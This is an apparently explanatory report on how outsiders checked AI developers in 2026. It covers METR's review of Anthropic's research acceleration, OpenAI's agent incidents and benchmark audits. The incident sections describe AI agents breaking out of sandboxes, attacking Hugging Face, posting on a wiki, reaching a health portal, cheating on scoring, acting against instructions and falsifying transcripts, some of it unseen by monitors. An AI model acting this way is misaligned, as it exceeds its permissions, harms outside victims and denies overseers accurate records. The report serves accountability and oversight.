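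Companies' right to withdraw may also have affected what METR wrote about those that stayed. METR acknowledges that it had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting detail was removed without a note.

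METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes that easier to believe. But the report is much better evidence about the industry than about any one company. Readers can't tell from it whether Meta monitors its agents as well as Google does, partly because the companies could ask METR to anonymise their information.

METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. These four companies should find it harder to leave silently that time, since people will notice if one is missing. A newcomer could still join and leave without anyone knowing. METR could prevent this by publishing the list of participants at the start, although some companies might then refuse to join.

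### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. This was close to the question it had accused Anthropic of overlooking in May. METR published its findings on 5 November.

METR had far more material this time. According to the extracts quoted by thezvi, it saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. It interviewed about 15 key employees, though the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR believed that the two staff members it worked with most closely were the ones who knew most about measuring this acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

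METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they were before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured improvement by how fast the models' scores rose on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

The comparison depends on where one places the break between the two periods, and it assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. METR's own judgement was less precise than the confidence interval, and it said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Its conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to test than, say, choosing a promising research question.

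Unreleased models made an important difference to the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR had scores for three recent ones, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and which Anthropic finished training between July and October. thezvi thinks that including these models defeats the argument that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. He observes that someone looking only at the public models could still make that argument. If he is right, outsiders could not have settled the matter by testing public models, however carefully.

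Several other estimates were in circulation by November, and they did not all measure the same thing:

| Source | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, a METR researcher (July) | Above 2 | Researchers' output with coding agents compared with their output before |
| Anthropic's risk report (August) | Below 2 | Speed of Anthropic's research compared with its speed without AI |
| Opus 5.5 system card (September) | At least 1.5 | Acceleration at Anthropic |
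| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Acceleration at Anthropic, before the newest internal models |
| METR (November) | 1.9 | Rate of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 |
| Anthropic staff, as reported by METR | About 12 | Employees' own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model |

thezvi is the source for the two system cards' figures and attributes the increase from about 1.7 to 1.9 to the additional internal models. Both cards are consistent with METR's result. The Opus 5.5 card gives only a minimum, and 1.7 is well inside METR's confidence interval, so the three figures are not evidence that the pace rose steadily over the autumn.

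Employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were straightforwardly true, Anthropic's models would probably be improving much more than twice as fast. People may be overestimating their gains, or they may be producing far more of the work that matters least. METR called these reports hard to interpret, which is consistent with its scepticism about the staff survey in May.

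METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it wasn't confident in its latest view.

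The METR team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to thezvi, which makes the result somewhat more credible. However, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may well like to hear that the company's research is going twice as fast, so its cooperation shouldn't be treated as an admission against its own interest.

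### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a comment that thezvi quoted, she wrote that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to "have already been crossed".

If she meant the threshold of making two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year, crossing it would make Anthropic's remaining promises to delay relevant, though whether they apply also depends on its rivals.

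METR found that Anthropic made about two years of progress in the past year, measured against the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy's test uses the pace from 2018 to 2024 instead. If progress was already faster in the later period, doubling it would more than satisfy the test, which would help Cotra's case.

Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the published figures do not prove it. The test concerns what a model could do, and METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI were responsible for 60% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.5. METR's range of uncertainty also extends well below 2.

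Anthropic's most recent published position, in its August risk report, was different. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Both positions may have been right when they were written, because the August report covered events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic had finished training Model 3 and Model 4, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

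thezvi also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR went on to review two sections of it anyway, and published its review of the section on automated research on the same day as the acceleration study.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded to the study that day. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He neither accepted nor rejected Cotra's reading, but promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood relative to the policy. That analysis will be useful, but Anthropic will still be judging for itself whether its promises have started to apply.

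### Open conclusions and open evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it but could not change METR's overall conclusions about risk. METR could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the report's findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

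METR's conclusions were therefore public, but much of its evidence was not, so readers knew what a well-informed reviewer believed but could not fully check whether it was right. In the 2025 review, the redactions were small and most of the evidence was public, so a sceptic could check much of the argument. In November 2026, METR had better evidence, but readers could see a smaller share of it.

The difference matters most where experts could reasonably disagree. According to METR's summary of the redactions, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal for such an important question.

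Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind the finding that no major one is in sight. An economist who suspects that the company will soon run short of computing power for experiments, and that the acceleration will then fade, can't test this against the company's data. A second opinion would have been most valuable on this question, because METR had already changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

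An estimate can be easier for outsiders to challenge when its evidence is public, even if the estimate is weaker. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, applied standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Anyone who thinks that AI writes longer or worse code can change his assumption and recalculate the result. METR's later study is based on much better information, but outsiders can't rework its calculations in this way.

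McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

The argument about a roadmap is serious. If a training method had doubled the pace of research, publishing it could easily do more harm than good. But Anthropic would also want to hide such a method from competitors if it cared only about profit, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more. The argument is also weaker for some evidence, such as a rough statement of how staff numbers had changed, which probably wouldn't help a rival much. METR did publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

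A different group of reviewers could give a second opinion without publication by examining the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms, without seeing METR's conclusions first. If they agreed with METR, readers would have more reason to believe both groups, and competitors would have learned nothing. thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report.

Until something like this happens, much depends on METR's own reliability. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR acknowledges that companies including Anthropic have given it free use of their models, although it takes no payment. It also proposes to study AI-driven acceleration at other developers. Even with heavy redactions, the same measurement at OpenAI or Google would help readers judge whether METR had found something specific to Anthropic or a change across the industry.

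## When safeguards failed in 2026, who found out?

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff had been seeing warning signs since late May. An incident is a harder test of a developer's internal checks than a review of its risk report, because it shows whether anyone noticed a failure that actually happened. In most of the year's known cases, OpenAI had some of the relevant information early, but in two of the best-known cases the public heard first from outsiders.

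### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards so the results would show their full ability. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

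| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage that agents had caused | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and took it offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
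| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | |

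OpenAI had enough information to intervene before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. One team noticed the agents' messages in May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant the messages were. An outside examiner who saw the June alert would have helped only if she had understood it better than the on-call staff, or had pressed them to explain why the test could continue.

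On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored outside the company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes what followed, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have identified OpenAI eventually.

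OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the monitors that read its models' chains of thought were not running on these tests. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But during the investigation, OpenAI also used hindsight to make a monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the system it ran on the records had the same improvements, the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle a failure nobody has seen before.

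OpenAI has since adopted some rules that an outsider could check. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An examiner with the alert log and the records of each run could find every case where responders missed that deadline.

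### What METR and Redwood could establish

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published the results of their investigation. OpenAI had asked the two nonprofits to investigate and had limited the period they examined, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs of May.

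The agreement also limited the investigators to seven questions. OpenAI had asked them to include one of these, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. A developer might welcome a yes, since it would shift some of the blame to the test. The investigators thought the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended and agents given those tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this view. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

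METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. Because the two sets overlapped, the total was about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

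The investigators then tested whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to check completeness, because a developer that removed an embarrassing transcript would also have to remove that agent's messages. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the test could not have exposed a careful deletion from both.

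The outside investigation added a good deal to OpenAI's summary. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board around that time, more than 90% quickly joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. OpenAI had quoted several agents that refused to join, which might make refusal seem fairly common.

The two accounts also differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI said a primary driver of the incident was agents looking up solutions online, though it also reported that they had tried to work out how the test was scored. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn about the scoring, and to a lesser extent to steal answers. If they are right, protecting the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

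The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries they found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This complicates the condition that the party under examination must not be able to shape the evidence unnoticed, because the models might shape it without the developer's knowledge. The AI agents that read most of the material for the investigators ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

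The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its planned repairs. They also could not ask how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm it. They had six days. The Decoder notes that METR had proposed investigations that would cover training and the likely effect of a developer's repairs, and had acknowledged that these could take weeks or months.

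They could therefore establish a lot about what the agents did, but very little about why nobody at OpenAI had stopped them. The public knows about the missed alerts mainly because OpenAI admitted them. The admission is fairly credible because it is embarrassing, but it may be incomplete. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. However, CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, and a firm in that position serves its client before the public.

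OpenAI could redact non-public information from the METR report, and the investigators changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. As with its Frontier Risk Report, METR says that concern about its relations with developers affected some of its drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with the power to demand the records would not need to worry about losing future access.

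### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), people had made only about 20 edits to the site in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

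OpenAI may have found out first. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had learned of the posts weeks earlier and kept them hidden while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, and that its legal team had not discouraged an investigation. If Reuters is right, OpenAI's internal detection worked, and the public found out only because the agents had posted where anyone could read.

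Outsiders also struggled to learn what OpenAI had told governments. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders could not tell from this whether OpenAI had reported the incident before Nightingale exposed it. US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

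The delay was longer in Australia. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and the government was not told until 10 September, 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. A short delay might be reasonable while a company confirms what its agents did, but 40 days would be hard to defend, because the operator of a health portal can't check for damage until it knows about the access.

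Victims don't always notice an attack. Hugging Face, a technology company, disclosed an attack on it within three days of the attack ending, but in the Medicare case the government did not know for 84 days.

### Two internal checks that worked

Developers also catch failures themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on hard problems for very long periods. During limited internal use, it repeatedly acted against its instructions in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then restored limited access.

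Outsiders could partly confirm one of these failures. OpenAI gave the model an exercise based on a public contest for training a small language model, and told it to post its results only on Slack. The model also submitted them to the contest's public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and they credited it in later entries. They could see the submission but couldn't tell that it broke an instruction, because only OpenAI had the instruction.

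The public has to take OpenAI's word for the rest. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. An examiner would want to grade the missed cases herself, ideally before learning OpenAI's grades.

On 20 July, OpenAI reported that it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The two statements are compatible because the first concerned one model's monitored internal use, while the attack came out of tests that the chain-of-thought monitors did not cover. But a company's report that it has observed no failures is reassuring only to the extent that its monitoring is complete.

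In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Shelving a finished model is a much costlier signal than promising to be careful, because the company gives up revenue. Outsiders can confirm that a model has not appeared on the market, but they can't tell whether the company held it back for safety, for lack of computing power, or because it performed poorly. To confirm the safety explanation, an examiner would need the test results, the date managers received them, and the record of the decision. The examiner would also want to know whether OpenAI had shelved the model for good or planned to release it after a small fix.

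### Who detected each failure, and how long disclosure took

| Case | Who detected it | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages and internet access in training (May) | An OpenAI team, in part | OpenAI, at a security conference in August | About ten weeks |
| Hugging Face attack (11 to 13 July) | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Three days after the attack ended; eight days for OpenAI's role |
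| German wiki posts | Nightingale; OpenAI weeks earlier, according to Reuters | Nightingale | Weeks after OpenAI's leaders knew, according to Reuters |
| Medicare portal (18 June) | OpenAI, in August | The government was told on 10 September | 84 days after access |
| Long-running model's failures | OpenAI | OpenAI, on 20 July | At least several weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal, on 28 September | Unclear, but before the planned release |
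| Six cases published with OpenAI's disclosure framework | OpenAI | OpenAI, on 16 September | 38 days after discovery for the newest; 114 days for at least two others |

OpenAI detected, or says it detected, most of these failures. This is weak evidence that insiders detect most failures, because the table can't include failures that nobody noticed or that a developer noticed and kept secret. It may also omit successful internal checks, since a developer that stops a bad test run has no duty to announce it.

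The same problem affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI accounts for most of the table partly because the Hugging Face attack led outsiders to look closely at it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have disclosed similar incidents months after they happened, and some failures have occurred inside tests run by outside evaluators. A company with no public incidents might have excellent safeguards or very poor monitoring. Even for OpenAI, the list is probably far from complete, because California's lawsuit alleges 80 incidents.

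The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake could be adapted to estimate how many AI incidents have been missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many fish in a second catch are marked. For AI incidents, the first catch would be the developer's internal list, and the second would be whatever outsiders found independently. Suppose the developer has listed 30 incidents and outsiders find ten, six of which are on the list. The developer has apparently found about 60% of all incidents, so the total is roughly 30 / 0.6, or 50. Together, the two sides know of 34, which leaves about 16 that nobody has found.

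The calculation assumes that the outsiders' ten incidents are a fair sample, but outsiders mostly find incidents that leave public traces, like the wiki posts, and the developer may find those more easily too. If so, the true total would be higher than 50. The developer would also have to deposit its list with someone trustworthy before outsiders published, or it could add their discoveries and claim it already knew about them. No developer is known to have made such a list available, so outsiders can't yet make even this rough estimate.

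### Can anyone check OpenAI's disclosure framework?

On 16 September, 12 days after Nightingale exposed the wiki posts, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it calls voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company now intends to publish cases even if it has not fully fixed the behaviour.

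Any employee can flag a possible case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate it. Investigators then establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
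| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may involve people outside the company | None |

OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The most serious cases may therefore have no deadline. There are good reasons for flexibility, such as giving a victim time to repair its systems before attackers read about the weakness. But in July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack one day after discovering it, and the framework would let it take much longer next time.

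The six cases published with the framework show how much faster OpenAI would have to disclose incidents. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered the newest case on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and at least two others on 25 May. In one of the cases discovered in May, a model uploaded a file to the internet without telling the user, so that it could cite the file as a source. This appears to be the incident that The Indian Express dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it and almost four more to disclose it. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does not shorten the time it takes to discover one.

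Outsiders can check part of the framework. If a report gives the date of discovery, anyone can count the business days until publication. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI put a case in the right track, and a case in the third track can never be overdue. They also can't see cases that employees flagged but senior staff decided not to publish. OpenAI correctly says that the published reports are individual examples and should not be taken to show how often misalignment occurs, but this leaves the public with no estimate of its frequency.

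*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists features that distinguish reporting systems, including who receives the reports, whether anyone enforces reporting, and whether people can report anonymously. OpenAI's framework is weak on the first two because the company receives reports about itself and nobody outside can make it publish them. Anonymity would matter to an employee who disagreed with a decision to keep a case secret, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders.

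OpenAI plans to work with other developers, outside researchers and regulators to develop more objective criteria for disclosure. In the meantime, it could make the framework much easier to check by publishing quarterly the number of cases employees had flagged, the number in each track and the number closed without disclosure. Rivals and attackers would learn little from these totals. An outside examiner could then review a random sample of those closed cases and judge whether OpenAI was right to keep them private. None of OpenAI's embedded assessments includes this task in its announced scope.

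## Can developers verify their outside examiners?

A developer can check much of an outside examiner's work. It can look for faults in her test, correct her factual mistakes and ask how she will run the test safely. But it can't certify her independence from the company, because anyone who doubts the company will doubt that assurance too.

### Tests that fail correct answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, takes its tasks from real software projects. The model reads a report of a problem and writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies hidden tests that came with the project's original fix. Programmers wrote those tests to check their own solution, so a different solution that works just as well can fail. In one task, the hidden tests load the function "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions.

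In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that others had built. Its experts reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which OpenAI released as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's later review of the benchmark, in which the company was partly checking its own selection. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests or descriptions.

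This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model often failed. It found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 tasks it didn't audit may have more. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% error rate that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

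OpenAI also found contamination, meaning models had seen tasks or answers during training. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Contamination inflates scores and overly strict tests lower them, so adjusting all the scores in one direction would not correct them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

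The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so OpenAI didn't learn how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. The true figure could be higher if the filter missed faulty tasks, or lower if the engineers called sound tasks broken because they expected to find faults.

Benchmarks outside programming have flaws too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI auditor to check 168 benchmarks. The auditor reported major flaws in 137 of the 500 tasks it examined from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but in only five of the 198 from GPQA Diamond, a science test.

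Developers can also help examiners get the best performance from a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times as much text to work with and improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. Using Codex probably raises the scores of OpenAI's models, but it also makes a test for dangerous abilities more demanding.

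### Who has checked OpenAI's audits?

An outsider criticised SWE-bench Pro more than four months before OpenAI did. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks and pleaded with readers not to switch. The most common fault it reported was that the tests barely checked the required work. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, also dropped the benchmark before OpenAI retracted its recommendation. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

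Two later studies examined every public task. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to look for tests that require details the task description doesn't specify. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Scale AI, repaired that company's benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | Tasks examined | Finding | Reason for caution |
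|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post (February) | 100, chosen at random | Many tests too lenient | Claude did much of the analysis |
| OpenAI (July) | 286 flagged tasks out of 731 | 200 or 249 broken | The benchmark scores OpenAI's models |
| Dan and colleagues (October) | 731 | 391 repaired, 89 discarded | Scale AI made the benchmark |
| Aggarwal and Hu (November) | 731 | 258 with overly strict tests | The judges were AI models and looked for one kind of fault |

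Scale AI's count is fairly close to OpenAI's estimate when limited to similar faults, although its total looks much worse. About half of the 480 tasks mainly had faults in the grading software or the environment. Another 190 had faults that resemble OpenAI's categories: unstated requirements, contradictions between description and test, or tests that checked too little. Those 190 tasks make up 26% of the benchmark, though Scale AI may have repaired some tasks that OpenAI would have considered usable.

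Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening a test can also let bad fixes through, so they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and only 29% of failed fixes then passed. The difference is good evidence that overly strict tests caused many of the original failures.

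But their evidence isn't wholly independent of OpenAI's. They measured the judges' accuracy on 112 tasks that people had already identified as too strict, and reviewers OpenAI hired in 2024 had identified 67 of them. If those reviewers shared a mistaken idea of what counts as too strict, the judges would have been scored as accurate for agreeing with it.

Checking OpenAI's verdicts one task at a time is harder. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, removed 113 faulty tasks from SWE-bench Pro, accepting only published evidence about individual tasks. Only one of those removals depended on OpenAI's audit.

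### Does it matter that OpenAI's own models take these tests?

OpenAI benefits commercially when people discard a test that its models fail. The timing of the second audit is a reason for suspicion. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI announced its findings as it released GPT-5.6 Sol. But the contamination finding undermined high scores as well as low ones, and the retraction revealed that OpenAI had given bad advice. OpenAI also did not lead on the repaired benchmark. Dan and colleagues report that its GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% of the repaired tasks, behind two models from Anthropic and one called Kimi K3.

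OpenAI's interest also depends on how it uses the score. An overly strict test makes a model look less useful to customers, but also less dangerous to the people deciding whether to release it. OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its safety framework, so a developer in a hurry to release a model might prefer to leave the faulty test alone.

These audits are therefore more convincing than one a developer might run on a test that had just shown its model to be dangerous. Even if every fault it reported were real, a developer could mislead people by auditing only the tests whose results it disliked. It could prevent this by choosing which tests to audit before seeing their results.

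Outside examiners have looked for the opposite error, in which a grader passes work that should fail. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, review fixes that the automatic grader had scored as correct. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

### How METR corrected its own figures

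METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR estimates how long skilled people take over each of about 230 tasks, has a model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

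Until March 2026, METR's calculation also included a penalty that grew with *β*², which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so METR had been overstating what those models could do. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR recorded the correction on 3 March in the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and explained it on 20 March in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), without saying who had found the mistake.

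An organisation that studies dangerous abilities may get more attention when its figures are high, so the correction arguably went against METR's interest. METR also reported how much other choices could change its results. Using other reasonable curves would cut recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven.

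Anyone with the equations could recognise that the penalty was a mistake, but other differences depend on judgement. OpenAI reports that in METR's test of GPT-5.4, the model's time horizon was roughly 13 hours before human reviewers threw out successes it achieved by cheating, and about six hours afterwards. A developer that disagreed with the reviewers would need to see the runs they disqualified.

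METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, which makes the statistics easy to check. An outsider had already reanalysed the data before the correction, in the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. A statistician who works with METR welcomed the scrutiny in the comments.

The tasks themselves are harder to check. METR keeps about 85% of them private so that developers can't train models on them, even by accident. But a developer that suspects a private task is broken can't examine it the way OpenAI examined SWE-bench.

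METR depends on developers in turn. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on some of the public tasks, so METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on them. Anthropic said it had not. METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised one group of these tasks, but it could not search the training data. A third party with access to both the private tasks and the training data could look for matches without showing either side the other's secrets.

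### Can an examiner run the test safely?

In July 2026, models reached real computer systems during two separate sets of tests by outside examiners. OpenAI (2026) described both in a post on 4 August.

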